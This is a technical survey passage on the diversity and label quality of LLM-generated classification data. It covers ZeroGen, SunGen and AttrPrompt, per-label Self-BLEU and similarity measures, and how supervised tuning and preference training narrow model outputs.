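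Generated data can have a lower or higher Self-BLEU than human-written data. ZeroGen's nucleus-sampled reviews had half the Self-BLEU of human-written reviews, but many of their labels were wrong. In *JAPAGEN* (2024), almost all the labels on the generated Japanese reviews were correct, and Self-BLEU was about twice that of human-written reviews.

### Adding a film title to the prompt

Looser sampling gets its variety from less probable words. Changing the prompt can add variety without that risk, and Ye and colleagues tried this in two steps:

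1. Give the model "Movie:" and an opening quotation mark, and let it complete a title, such as "Fist Fight".
2. Put the title into the review template, which becomes: The movie review in negative sentiment for movie "Fist Fight" is: and let the model write the review.

With nucleus sampling and 100,000 examples, this raised DistilBERT's accuracy on IMDb from 81.84% to 83.40%. On SST-2, a collection of short film-review sentences, it rose only 0.11 points, from 86.24% to 86.35%.

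Ye and colleagues attribute the IMDb gain to more diverse data. This is plausible, but they give no Self-BLEU for the version without titles, and rewording the prompt could have a similar effect. A template with no title, beginning "Task: Write a review for a good movie", also reached 83.40% on IMDb but only 78.90% on SST-2, while the title template did well on both.

### Removing the wrong labels afterwards

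In *Self-Guided Noise-Free Data Generation for Efficient Zero-Shot Learning*, Gao, Pi and colleagues (2022) kept nucleus sampling and tried to limit the damage from bad examples. They had noticed that an LSTM trained on ZeroGen data soon got worse on real test reviews while fitting its training data better, which suggested that it was learning the errors in that data.

SunGen gives every synthetic example a weight between 0 and 1, without using human labels. It alternates between two loops. The inner loop trains a student model, counting each example in proportion to its weight. The outer loop tests the student on synthetic examples and adjusts the weights to reduce the student's loss, a measure of how wrong its predictions are.

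The difficulty is that the examples in the outer loop have wrong labels too. Gao and colleagues deal with this by choosing a loss that, for any given text, adds up to a constant $C$ over all possible labels. Suppose there are two classes, a random share $\eta$ of the labels is wrong, and the student's loss on the correct label is $\ell$. The expected loss on the noisy label is then

$$(1-\eta)\,\ell+\eta\,(C-\ell)=(1-2\eta)\,\ell+\eta C$$

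If fewer than half the labels are wrong, $1-2\eta$ is positive, so the student with the lowest average loss on the noisy labels also has the lowest on the correct ones. A generator's mistakes are not random in this way. Gao and colleagues prove versions of this result for less uniform errors, but these need stronger assumptions, so the experiments matter more than the proof.

The IMDb experiment assigned weights to a million synthetic reviews. Only 4.6% of the 10,000 reviews with the lowest weights had correct labels, so the method clearly found bad examples. Using the weights to select 200,000 reviews for training hardly changed Self-BLEU, but it raised DistilBERT's accuracy from 84.3% to 89.4%, compared with 87.2% when trained on the human dataset. The LSTM's accuracy rose from 71.5% to 84.1%, although Ye and colleagues had reported 79.8% for an LSTM trained on 200,000 unselected reviews,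 so the true gain may be smaller.

Better labels aren't the whole explanation. Label correctness on IMDb rose from 75.9% to 82.3%, but on Amazon product reviews and Yelp restaurant reviews it fell by about four points, and the students improved there as well. Gao and colleagues think that the weights also removed easy, redundant examples. (Their 75.9% for unselected IMDb reviews is well below the 82.5% in the ZeroGen table for the same decoding rule, which is another reason not to take the absolute level of label correctness too seriously.)

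Chung, Kamar and Amershi (2023), in *Increasing Diversity While Maintaining Accuracy*, tested more directly how much wrong labels limit the benefit of diverse data. They generated data for eight tasks with a version of GPT-3, and tried to make it more diverse by raising the temperature from 0.3 to 1.3 and by making tokens less probable if they had already appeared often in the dataset. Both changes increased diversity, measured as the average distance between a language model's internal representations of the texts, but lowered label accuracy.

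With the original labels, the two changes together improved student accuracy by 9.4 points. When Chung and colleagues corrected the labels in both the plain and the diverse datasets, the improvement almost doubled, to 17.8 points. Most of the corrections came from classifiers trained on human datasets, which stood in for human annotators, so someone without such data would have to pay people to correct the labels.

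### Newer generators

The ZeroGen results come from GPT-2 XL, a small model from 2019 that often failed to write what the prompt asked for. A model that follows instructions well should make far fewer label errors at the same settings, so the percentages above are poor estimates for current models.

A newer or larger model doesn't always produce better training data, though. Ye and colleagues also tried OPT, with 175 billion parameters, using the same prompts and decoding rule. With OPT's data, DistilBERT's score rose from 25.5% to 33.3% on SQuAD but fell from 84.3% to 80.0% on IMDb. In *UNIGEN*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2024) compared GPT-2 XL with three newer models of similar size in a related set-up. Averaged over seven sentiment tests, students reached 75.7% with GPT-2 XL and between 66.7% and 74.1% with the newer models. Choi and colleagues used the same prompts and settings for every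 model, and note that each may need its own.

Later experiments with temperature have mostly found small effects on student models. *BARE* (2025) reports generally small gains from changing the temperature of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct between 0.5 and 1.0. In *Augmenting Human-Annotated Training Data with Large Language Model Generation and Distillation* (2025), temperatures from 0.3 to 1 gave improvements that were probably not statistically significant. *Private Seeds, Public LLMs* (2026), which used Microsoft's Phi-4 as the generator, found that a higher temperature lowered Self-BLEU but had little effect on accuracy.

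*CoT-Factory* (2026) is an exception. Its generator filled in missing reasoning in records of AI agents at work, a different task from writing labelled texts, and a quality check screened the results. Most of the reasoning passed the check at temperatures of 0.3 and above, but raising the temperature further still improved the student model by 6.67 points on a set of agent tasks. Like the GPT-3 result, this suggests that diversity helps most when something else keeps errors out.

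## How ChatGPT repeated itself within news and review topics in AttrPrompt

ChatGPT follows instructions far better than ZeroGen's GPT-2 XL, but it had gone through preference training, which tends to narrow a model's outputs, as the next section explains. In *Large Language Model as Attributed Training Data Generator*, Yu, Zhuang and colleagues (2023) used the ChatGPT model gpt-3.5-turbo to write datasets with many classes: New York Times stories on 26 topics, Amazon reviews of 23 kinds of product, Reddit posts for 45 communities and Stack Exchange posts on 50 subjects. For each task, they generated as many texts as the human training set contains, which is between 9,000 and 27,000.

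The AttrPrompt paper compares two prompts. The plain, label-conditioned prompt tells the model that it is a news writer and asks for a story on a given topic. The other, called AttrPrompt, also specifies details that change from one request to the next, such as the place and the writing style.

For the class "federal budget", the paper prints three stories from the plain prompt. All three open with "Washington D.C." and then announce a budget:

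- "The United States government has recently passed its federal budget"
- "The Trump administration released its proposed budget"
- "The U.S. federal government has presented its budget"

In one of the two human-written stories for the same class, Detroit's emergency manager asks creditors to accept a fraction of what the city owes them. In the other, the Postal Service asks Congress for more freedom to run its business. Neither story is about a budget announcement.

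AttrPrompt's three stories are about a German agency that explains budget policy to the public, the role of Mexico's central bank, and cuts to a regional development foundation in Japan. The last is slightly odd because Japan is not a federation and so has no federal budget. Combining a topic with a place at random risks errors like this.

### How Yu and colleagues measured diversity

Yu and colleagues used three measures instead of Self-BLEU. Other researchers later calculated Self-BLEU for AttrPrompt, and the section on retrieved documents gives their results.

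**Vocabulary size** is the number of different words in a dataset. The human news stories contain 70,800, those generated with the plain prompt 20,600, and those generated with AttrPrompt 21,400. Varying the prompt hardly increased the vocabulary. Part of the gap to the human stories may come from length, because AttrPrompt asks for at most 150 words. On Stack Exchange, varying the prompt raised the count more, from 13,300 to 17,800, but the human-written texts contain 52,300.

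**Average pairwise similarity** (APS) compares meanings. A language model turns each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar content close together. The cosine of the angle between two embeddings is 1 if they point the same way and about 0 if the texts are unrelated. For $N$ texts with embeddings $e_1,\dots,e_N$, *Attributes as Textual Genes* (2025) gives the formula as

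$$\text{APS}=\frac{1}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j\neq i}\cos(e_i,e_j)$$

Within-class APS compares only pairs with the same label, and between-class APS compares only pairs with different labels. On Reddit, within-class APS was 0.261 for human posts, 0.818 for the plain prompt and 0.474 for AttrPrompt. By this measure, the plain prompt's posts for a given community were much more alike than human posts were, and AttrPrompt closed about 60% of that gap.

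**Inter-sample n-gram frequency** (INGF) is harder to interpret than APS, so APS is the safer guide to the AttrPrompt data. *Multi-Sample Prompting and Actor-Critic Prompt Optimization for Diverse Synthetic Data Generation* (El-Hajjami and Salinesi, 2025) describes INGF as how often the same 3-grams appear in different texts. By that definition, a low value means diversity. Yu and colleagues treat a high value as a sign of diversity, and the human datasets have the highest values in their results. Their scores are in the thousands, while El-Hajjami and Salinesi's are around 2, so the two papers probably use the same name for different calculations.

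### Why repetition has to be measured within each label

The news results show how misleading an average over a whole dataset can be.

| News stories | APS within topics | APS between topics | APS of the whole dataset |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human dataset | 0.358 | 0.098 | 0.122 |
| Plain prompt | 0.568 | 0.101 | 0.135 |
| AttrPrompt | 0.474 | 0.159 | 0.182 |

The plain prompt's stories are more alike than AttrPrompt's within topics (0.568 against 0.474), but they look more diverse over the whole dataset (0.135 against 0.182). Choosing a prompt by the whole-dataset score would therefore favor the plain prompt, even though it repeatedly produces stories about Washington.

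The whole-dataset figure is a weighted average of the other two, with almost all the weight on pairs from different topics. With 26 topics of equal size, only about 4% of pairs share a topic. The published numbers imply a weight of about 7% for these pairs, perhaps because Yu and colleagues averaged by topic first, but this changes little. AttrPrompt lowered similarity within topics by 0.094, which at a weight of 7% lowers the average by about 0.007. It raised similarity between topics by 0.058, which at a weight of 93% raises the average by about 0.054. The net increase is 0.047, which equals the gap in the last column.

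Similarity between topics probably rose because every topic drew on the same continents and writing styles. A tennis story and a budget story have more in common if both take place in Africa. On Reddit, where the main attributes were specific to each community, similarity between classes fell, and AttrPrompt's examples also looked more diverse across the whole dataset.

In an extreme case, a generator might write one story per topic and copy it several hundred times. Similarity within topics would then be 1, the worst possible value. But if stories on different topics had a similarity of 0.10, the average over all pairs would be only about 0.13, which is lower than AttrPrompt's 0.182.

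Pairwise Self-BLEU has the same weakness, because it is also an average over pairs. Standard Self-BLEU is less affected, because copies on the same topic raise the score however many other topics there are. But in a random sample of 1,000 texts, each text has about 500 references from its own class if there are two classes, and fewer than 40 if there are 26. The news dataset could therefore look less repetitive than a set of film reviews only because the sample contains fewer stories per topic. The pooled score also counts stock phrases shared by stories on different topics, so it doesn't separate repetition within topics from repetition across them.

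To compare a generated dataset with a human one, it is better to compute Self-BLEU separately for each label, with the same number of texts every time:

1. Split both datasets by label.
2. Choose a sample size $m$ that every label can supply in both datasets, and drop labels that are too small from both. This matters for the news data, where the largest topic in the human dataset has 357 times as many texts as the smallest. With 9,000 texts in total, the smallest can't have more than 25.
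3. Draw $m$ texts at random from each label. If one dataset has much longer texts, cut them to a similar length.
4. Score each text against the other $m-1$ texts with its label, with the same n-gram length, tokeniser and smoothing throughout.
5. Average the scores within each label, and then average over the labels.

With $C$ labels and a sample $S_c$ of $m$ texts for label $c$, the result is

$$\text{Self-BLEU}_{\text{within}}=\frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C}\text{Self-BLEU}(S_c),\qquad |S_c|=m$$

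Checking each label separately also helps, since an average over 26 labels can hide one very repetitive topic. Repeating the random draw a few times shows how much of a difference is due to chance. Equal sample sizes are also good practice for data without labels. For example, *Parameterized Synthetic Text Generation with SimpleStories* (2025) compares two collections of generated stories using 1,000 random texts from each.

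### How AttrPrompt varies the prompt

The method takes some human effort, but needs no human-written examples.

1. **List the attributes.** Yu and colleagues asked ChatGPT what matters in a varied set of news stories and chose from its suggestions. They kept subtopic, place, style and length, and dropped others, such as multimedia.
2. **List values for each attribute.** For news, there are six continents, five writing styles, two length ranges and about ten subtopics per topic. ChatGPT suggested the subtopics, which for astronomy include black holes and space tourism.
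3. **Filter ambiguous values.** "Effect of trade tariffs on manufacturing companies" is a reasonable subtopic for the class "economy", but it also fits "international business". For each class, the researchers asked ChatGPT for the five most similar classes, then asked whether each value was related to any of them. If it was, they removed it.
4. **Draw a combination.** For each new text, a program picks one value per attribute at random and puts them into the prompt, for example defence spending, North America, investigative journalism and 30 to 80 words.

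The news attributes give about 600 combinations per topic, and each topic needs around 350 stories. If every combination is equally likely, more than half of the stories come from a prompt that no other story in the topic shares.

Yu and colleagues trained BERT, a small language model, on each dataset and tested it on human-written texts. For comparison, they also tried a longer fixed prompt that included ChatGPT's own explanation of the task. The table gives BERT's accuracy in per cent.

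| Training data | News | Amazon | Reddit | Stack Exchange |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human dataset | 83.8 | 82.2 | 84.2 | 67.6 |
| Plain prompt | 75.5 | 57.3 | 53.5 | 42.9 |
| Plain prompt with explanation | 79.6 | 56.4 | 54.6 | 44.8 |
| AttrPrompt, unfiltered | 80.4 | 61.7 | 61.2 | 45.9 |
| AttrPrompt, filtered | 81.3 | 66.1 | 63.3 | 49.0 |

AttrPrompt beat the plain prompt by 6 to 10 points, but not all of that gain came from diversity. On Amazon and Stack Exchange, about half came from the filter, which is meant to keep the classes apart. On news, the longer fixed prompt achieved 4.1 of the 5.8 points without any variation, so much of that gain may come from better instructions.

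Another experiment better isolates the effect of variation. When the researchers fixed one attribute at a time and left the others random, the student's accuracy usually fell. They then combined the best value of every attribute into a single fixed prompt. The student did significantly worse with this prompt than with random combinations, even though the prompt was just as detailed.

The gains also depend on the task. With 6,000 texts per dataset and DistilBERT as the student, AttrPrompt gained 8.4 points on a four-class news task but only 0.3 on IMDb film reviews.

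Varied prompts made each text far more useful. AttrPrompt matched or beat the full plain-prompt dataset on all four tasks with 5% of the ChatGPT spending. At the paper's prices, 5% of the cost of 9,000 plain news stories would buy about 330 varied ones, or 12 to 13 per topic. Most of the plain dataset added very little that a student model could use.

On news, raising the temperature did not bring the plain prompt up to AttrPrompt's accuracy. The plain prompt reached 76.0% at a temperature of 1, 76.8% at 1.5 and 76.6% at 2, while AttrPrompt reached 81.3% at 1 and dropped to 79.5% at 2. One likely reason is that a higher temperature mostly changes the wording of a story, and the plain prompt's stories also varied too little in subject.

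With the plain prompt, student models trained on ChatGPT's data did worse on average than those trained on data from text-curie-001, an older OpenAI model. This was no longer the case with AttrPrompt.

### Narrow wording and narrow content

Generated examples can be narrow in topic but varied in wording, or the reverse. If a generator wrote fifty budget stories in completely different words, all about the same bill in Washington, their Self-BLEU would be low. Self-BLEU would be high for fifty versions of "The government has passed its budget" that each name a different country, although this set covers more of the world.

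To study where the news stories were set, Yu and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise the continent, using AttrPrompt's stories labelled with the continents from their prompts. ChatGPT had followed the requested place in 96% of the stories they checked by hand. The classifier placed 68% of the plain prompt's stories in North America and 0.7% in Africa. It was less reliable on these than on the others, agreeing with human annotators 82% of the time, mainly because many of the stories had no clear location.

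The human stories also lean heavily towards North America, as one would expect from a New York newspaper, so the skew alone doesn't distinguish ChatGPT's stories from human ones. The difference is clearer in individual topics such as tennis, where human stories were set in North America much more often than in Oceania, while the reverse was true of stories from the plain prompt. A student model trained on the plain-prompt data could learn to treat an Australian setting as a sign of tennis. AttrPrompt weakens such links by spreading its stories roughly evenly over six continents, but that doesn't match the human distribution either.

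In *Linguistic and Argument Diversity in Synthetic Data for Function-Calling Agents*, Greenstein, Karnin and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction for programs that turn a request into a command. In their example, a generator can vary the wording of a question about a share price and still produce questions mostly about famous companies such as Apple. They therefore choose varied values first, such as the company, and then write varied requests to match. At both steps, they prefer candidates that add most to the diversity of the existing data. They avoid fixed lists of attributes or personas because someone has to adapt these to every new subject.

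### Does it still work with newer models?

Varied prompts still help in later tests, but the gains tend to be smaller and depend on what varies. None of the tests below repeats the AttrPrompt tasks, so they can't show how much of the difference comes from the newer generators.

The broadest one covers six models. In *Useful Diversity or Hallucinated Variety?*, Ventirozos, Armitage and colleagues (2026) generated search queries for a British car marketplace. Each prompt listed filters, such as make and maximum price, for the model to express as a shopper would. They then trained a student model to turn queries back into filters.

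The researchers varied the personality in the prompt (with random levels of traits such as politeness and hesitancy), the form of the query (such as a question or a string of keywords), and the suggested adjectives (such as "reliable"). The table shows Self-BLEU-4 for four of the generators, the mean for all six, and the F1 of a student trained on data from all six. F1 is scored out of 100 and falls when the student misses or invents filters.

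| Prompt | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3-Next | Mean of six | Student F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain | 0.662 | 0.582 | 0.591 | 0.524 | 0.591 | 76.0 |
| Query form | 0.649 | 0.469 | 0.440 | 0.645 | 0.568 | 76.9 |
| Personality | 0.658 | 0.547 | 0.610 | 0.641 | 0.610 | 78.0 |
| Personality and adjectives | 0.651 | 0.523 | 0.608 | 0.641 | 0.605 | 79.4 |
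| All three | 0.654 | 0.422 | 0.368 | 0.645 | 0.550 | 79.6 |

Every varied prompt improved the student, by 0.9 to 3.6 points across the experiment. These gains are smaller than AttrPrompt's, but the plain prompt here was already less repetitive in one way, because the filters changed with each request. The varied prompts were also longer, and Ventirozos and colleagues did not test a fixed prompt of the same length.

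The same instructions affected the generators very differently. GPT-5.4 hardly changed, Claude and Gemini became much less repetitive with all three kinds of variation, and Qwen became more repetitive. Self-BLEU also predicted the student's score poorly. Adding a personality raised mean Self-BLEU slightly and F1 by 2 points, while varying the query form lowered Self-BLEU but raised F1 by only 0.9 points.

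A probable reason is that prompts for keyword-style queries led generators to drop words such as "under" and "within", which mark a price or distance limit. Three AI judges examined the 927 test queries that every student got wrong. They marked 28% of those written with a personality alone as unfaithful to the filters, compared with 42% of those written with all three kinds of variation. A human check found the judges too strict, so the ranking of the prompts is more informative than the percentages. A persona can also add unrequested content, as when Gemini put one persona's home town into a query that should have had no location.

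Compact attributes may be less prone to this than long descriptions of a person. In *PersonaFactory*, Doan, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) rewrote user prompts in many styles and found that structured style attributes preserved the original intent better than free-text personas and matched the intended style about as well.

AttrPrompt's news attributes mix topic and style, and Abbasiantaeb, Belligoli and colleagues (2026), in *The Significance of Style Diversity in Annotation-Free Synthetic Data Generation*, tested the two separately. They had GPT-4.1-mini write customer dialogues from descriptions of what the customer wants, such as changing a booking, and trained two students to recognise these intents. These are the students' accuracies in per cent:

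| Student and test data | No attributes | Topic only | Style only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-1B, company's travel chats | 66.0 | 71.5 | 75.1 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, public dataset | 74.8 | 76.6 | 78.1 |
| DistilRoBERTa, company's travel chats | 63.4 | 59.5 | 66.2 |
| DistilRoBERTa, public dataset | 79.5 | 76.4 | 81.3 |

Style attributes, such as slang or curt commands, helped in all four cases. Topic attributes helped the Llama student and hurt the smaller one. Abbasiantaeb and colleagues note that the topic attributes mostly changed names and numbers, such as the destination. These details matter little for recognising an intent, whereas a subtopic in a news task is close to the label, so the two results don't really conflict.

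The evidence that persona prompts make wording more varied is weaker. In *Measuring diversity of synthetic prompts and data generated with fine-grained persona prompting*, Kambhatla, Shaib and Govindarajan (2025) gave two models 100 creative-writing tasks, with and without personas. One of their measures of repetition was the compression ratio, which is higher for repetitive text because a compression program can shrink it more. For DeepSeek-V3, the ratio was 2.36 without a persona, 2.30 with a short one such as "a PR manager" and 2.27 with a detailed one. Asking for a shorter answer without a persona gave 2.29. These results give little evidence of how much personas would vary 100 answers to the same prompt, because each set of 100 answers covered 100 different tasks.

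A dataset can also need more texts than there are combinations of attributes. El-Hajjami and Salinesi used GPT-4.1-nano to write 500 software requirements per label from 72 combinations, so they had to use each prompt about seven times. When they asked for 20 texts per request instead of one, within-dataset APS fell by 22 to 28% and the student models' F1 rose by 6 to 44 points, depending on the task.

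## Why preference training makes a model favour the same sentences

Chat models can be far more repetitive than ChatGPT was in its budget stories. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports five separate requests for a joke about cars. In every joke, the car got a flat tyre because it "ran over a fork in the road". In response to three requests for a story starting with "Without a goodbye,", all three stories continued with "Elara vanished. Her side of the bed was cold".

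A base model, which has only learned to predict text, usually gives more varied answers. Developers turn it into a chat model in stages:

1. **Supervised fine-tuning.** The model learns to imitate example answers, written by people or by other models.
2. **Preference training.** In the classic version, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict which answer they prefer, and training then makes high-scoring answers more probable. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses such comparisons without a separate reward model.
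3. **Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks**, such as maths and code. Many recent models have this stage too.

### Sixteen summaries of the same post

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues compared models before and after preference training in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (2023). They taught the models to summarise Reddit posts, first from about 120,000 example summaries and then from about 64,000 human comparisons. Each model then wrote 16 summaries for each of 500 posts, at a temperature of 1.

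One of their measures counts the different n-grams in a set of texts, up to length 5, and divides by the number to expect if the words were drawn at random. Another is 1 minus the average cosine similarity between the texts' embeddings, so it measures variety of meaning. Higher is more diverse on both. These are the scores for the largest model in their OPT series, with 6.7 billion parameters:

| Texts compared | Measure | Supervised tuning only | After RLHF |
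| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16 summaries of one post | n-grams | 0.79 | 0.07 |
| 16 summaries of one post | meaning | 0.45 | 0.06 |
| One summary each of many posts | n-grams | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| One summary each of many posts | meaning | 0.73 | 0.73 |

After RLHF, the 16 summaries of each post were nearly identical, while summaries of different posts varied as much as before, except in the smaller OPT models, where variety of meaning across posts fell by between 0.02 and 0.10. Reusing one label-conditioned prompt is like asking a model to summarise the same post thousands of times. AttrPrompt varies the prompt, which is closer to supplying a new post each time, and this may be part of why it helps with a model like ChatGPT.

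Kirk and colleagues note that earlier studies had already measured diversity with Self-BLEU and found less of it after RLHF. Their own clear result comes from short summaries, so it is less general than the table might suggest. They saw no meaningful differences in diversity when they tested models tuned to follow instructions, though they suspect that their measures don't work well on long answers.

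### The sharpening argument

Why would training on preferences have this effect? Zhang and colleagues derive one answer from the objective that RLHF maximises. Let $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ be the probability that the model gives text $y$ in response to prompt $x$ before preference training, and $\pi(y\mid x)$ the probability afterwards. With a reward $r(x,y)$ for each text, the objective is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}),\qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

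The KL term measures how far the new model has moved from the reference model, and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. Without the penalty, the best policy would write only the highest-scoring text.

To find the optimum, define

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting this into the objective turns it into $\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. The first part doesn't depend on $\pi$, and the KL term is zero only if $\pi=\pi^*$. So $\pi^*$ is the optimum.

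Now suppose that raters have some liking for familiar text. Zhang and colleagues use the reference model's log-probability as a stand-in for familiarity and add it to the reward. Leaving out $x$ and $y$ to keep the formula short, the reward becomes

$$r=q+\alpha\log\pi_{\text{ref}}$$

where $q$ is how good the answer really is and $\alpha$ is the strength of the bias. (Their version has an extra term that depends only on the prompt, which cancels out.) Since $\exp\!\big(\tfrac{\alpha}{\beta}\log\pi_{\text{ref}}\big)=\pi_{\text{ref}}^{\alpha/\beta}$, the optimum becomes

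$$\pi^*\ \propto\ \pi_{\text{ref}}^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\cdot e^{\,q/\beta}$$

If several answers are equally good, the last factor is the same for all of them, so their probabilities differ only because of the reference probability, which is raised to a power above 1. Raising it to that power shifts probability from rare answers to common ones.

Take five equally good openings for a positive film review, with invented probabilities:

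| Opening | Before | Power 2 (α = β) | Power 3 (α = 2β) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| This film is | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| What a joy | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| I went in expecting | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| From the opening shot | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Rarely does a film | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Chance that two reviews open alike | 0.27 | 0.43 | 0.60 |

For the last column, the cubes of the five probabilities are 0.0640, 0.0156, 0.0034, 0.0017 and 0.0005, which add up to 0.0852. Dividing 0.0640 by that sum gives the first opening a probability of 0.75. The last opening goes from appearing in one review in 12 to about one in 170.

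Raising probabilities to the power 3 is the same as sampling at a temperature of 1/3, but here the change is in the model itself. A user could undo this by setting the temperature to 3, but that would also divide the exponent $q/\beta$ by 3, so the model would lose much of its preference for good answers along with its preference for familiar ones.

### Do raters really prefer familiar text?

Psychologists have found that people tend to like familiar things and to trust text that is easy to process. Zhang and colleagues looked for the same tendency in HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of answers that responded to the same prompt and had equal correctness ratings, then checked whether the answer to which a base model assigned a higher probability was also rated more helpful.

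The more typical answer usually won. The estimate of $\alpha$ was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of about 0.07. An answer one standard deviation more typical than its rival had a predicted chance of winning 17 to 19 percentage points higher than an answer one standard deviation less typical than its rival.

They also checked 2,500 pairs from each of four other preference datasets, using five base models. The models assigned the preferred answer a higher probability than the rejected one 4 to 12 percentage points more often than chance. This evidence is weaker because most of these datasets have no separate correctness ratings, and the preferences in one came from GPT-4.

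The HelpSteer test also has a limitation, because two equally correct answers can differ in clarity, organisation or how well they address the question. A clear answer is probably both more helpful and more likely under a base model, so some of the measured $\alpha$ could be a preference for better writing.

It's also hard to tell how much sharpening a bias of this size would cause. Zhang and colleagues fitted $\alpha$ to the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole text, so for a text of $L$ tokens the exponent would be about $1+\alpha/(\beta L)$. With $\alpha=0.57$ and the $\beta=0.05$ that Kirk and colleagues used, the exponent would be about 1.6 for a 20-token review and 1.1 for a 100-token one. These are rough estimates because $\alpha$ and $\beta$ come from different set-ups, but both are well below the exponent of 3 in the example.

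Preference training can narrow a model without any such bias. Suppose two openings are equally probable at first, and the reward model scores one of them just 0.1 higher for no good reason. With $\beta=0.05$, the optimum multiplies that opening's odds by $e^{2}$, or about 7.4, which gives it 88% of the two openings' combined probability. The favoured opening need not be the one that was most common before training.

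When Kirk and colleagues increased the penalty $\beta$, the summaries of each post became less diverse. Neither explanation accounts for this result, because a larger $\beta$ should keep the model closer to its starting point and so preserve diversity. The derivation describes the best possible model under the objective, which training may not reach, so part of the loss of diversity probably comes from the training process itself.

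### Much of the loss comes earlier

Zhang and colleagues also measured diversity at each training stage of Tulu 3, a 70-billion-parameter chat model whose developers published the intermediate versions. When the model was asked directly to continue poems, its score for variety of meaning fell from 45.4% in the base version to 20.8% after supervised tuning and 10.8% after preference training with DPO. Each stage roughly halved the score, but the larger absolute drop came before preference training, so raters' tastes can't have directly caused it.

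Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed the losses in more detail in Olmo 3, an open model family with 7 billion parameters. One base model had been developed into three lines:

- **Think** learned from about 2.3 million examples of step-by-step reasoning, written by two other models, and then went through DPO and reinforcement learning.
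- **Instruct** started from Think's supervised version. It had its own supervised tuning, on more varied data from several sources, followed by DPO and reinforcement learning.
- **RL-Zero** skipped supervised tuning and DPO and went straight to reinforcement learning.

Every model wrote 16 answers to each prompt in 15 tasks. The table shows the average change in variety of meaning at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's variety.

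| Stage | Think | Instruct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Supervised tuning | −62 | −38 |
| DPO | −4 | −23 |
| Reinforcement learning | +4 | −5 |
| Left at the end | 38 | 34 |

RL-Zero kept 93% of its diversity. In Think, supervised tuning caused nearly all the loss, leaving little for DPO to remove. Instruct's supervised tuning restored a median 40% of the diversity that Think's had removed, which suggests that the breadth of the examples matters a lot. A model that learns from two teachers will tend to pick up their habits. The comparison doesn't prove that breadth was the cause, because the Think and Instruct data differed in many other ways, and Instruct inherited what Think had already learned.

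The supervised examples are themselves synthetic, so a chat model used to write training data may repeat itself because the models that wrote those examples did. These teacher models had also been tuned, so raters' preferences could still contribute indirectly.

Chat formatting may also contribute. A chat model receives its prompt in a template that marks where the user's turn and the answer begin. Yun, An and colleagues (2025) conclude in *The Price of Format* that current prompting conventions of this kind may suppress diversity. The reasoning that Think writes before it answers does not seem to be a cause. When Karouzos and colleagues switched it off, accuracy fell by 8 to 32% on the six tasks with checkable answers, but the answers were generally no more varied.

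The Olmo results also suggest that n-gram scores such as Self-BLEU can miss a loss of variety in meaning. On story writing, Think's variety of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20, while its n-gram variety rose from 0.23 to 0.80. In the summarisation experiment, both had fallen. One possible reason is that the Olmo base model sometimes got stuck in loops. Repeated phrases within a story lower the n-gram variety score even if the stories have nothing in common.

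### Some of the lost variety was wrong answers

A model that answers a sum correctly every time gives less diverse answers than one that gets it wrong in ten different ways, but this loss of diversity is an improvement. Karouzos and colleagues tried to separate it from the harmful kind. On the six tasks with checkable answers, they measured diversity among all 16 answers and then among only the correct ones. If the loss disappears when the wrong answers are excluded, it came mostly from the model making fewer errors.

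On a test of following precise instructions, 83% of the loss in variety remained among correct answers, so most of it was real narrowing. On a set of short programming problems, only 38% remained. Think also kept more variety among correct answers than Instruct did.

As the output narrowed, individual answers improved. On grade-school maths, the base model solved 56% of the problems on a single attempt and Think solved 93%, but all the models solved 94 to 97% at least once in 16 attempts. Training had mainly made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve. An AI judge also preferred Think's and Instruct's stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time, even though the number of distinct stories among 16 attempts fell from about 6.9 to 2.6. RL-Zero kept the variety, but its stories won only about half of their comparisons.

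In training data, too, some variety comes from bad answers. ZeroGen's loosely sampled reviews were varied, but many had the wrong label. However, sharpening also makes good answers rarer. "Rarely does a film" is as good an opening for a positive review as "This film is", and a dataset gains nothing when the first nearly vanishes. Sharpening does the most damage when many answers are equally good, as they are when a model is asked to write a thousand examples of one class.

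### Different models, similar answers

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, give some reason to doubt that using several generators instead of one reduces repetition much. They collected about 26,000 open-ended requests that people had made to a chatbot, chose 100 of them and had each model answer every request 50 times, at a temperature of 1 and a top-p of 0.9. Their main results cover 25 models.

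In 79% of cases, a single model's 50 answers to a request had an average cosine similarity above 0.8. Between different models, the average was still 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o both produced the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our" when asked to describe a range of phone cases. Two Qwen models, which come from the same company, wrote exactly the same motto for a self-help page: "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

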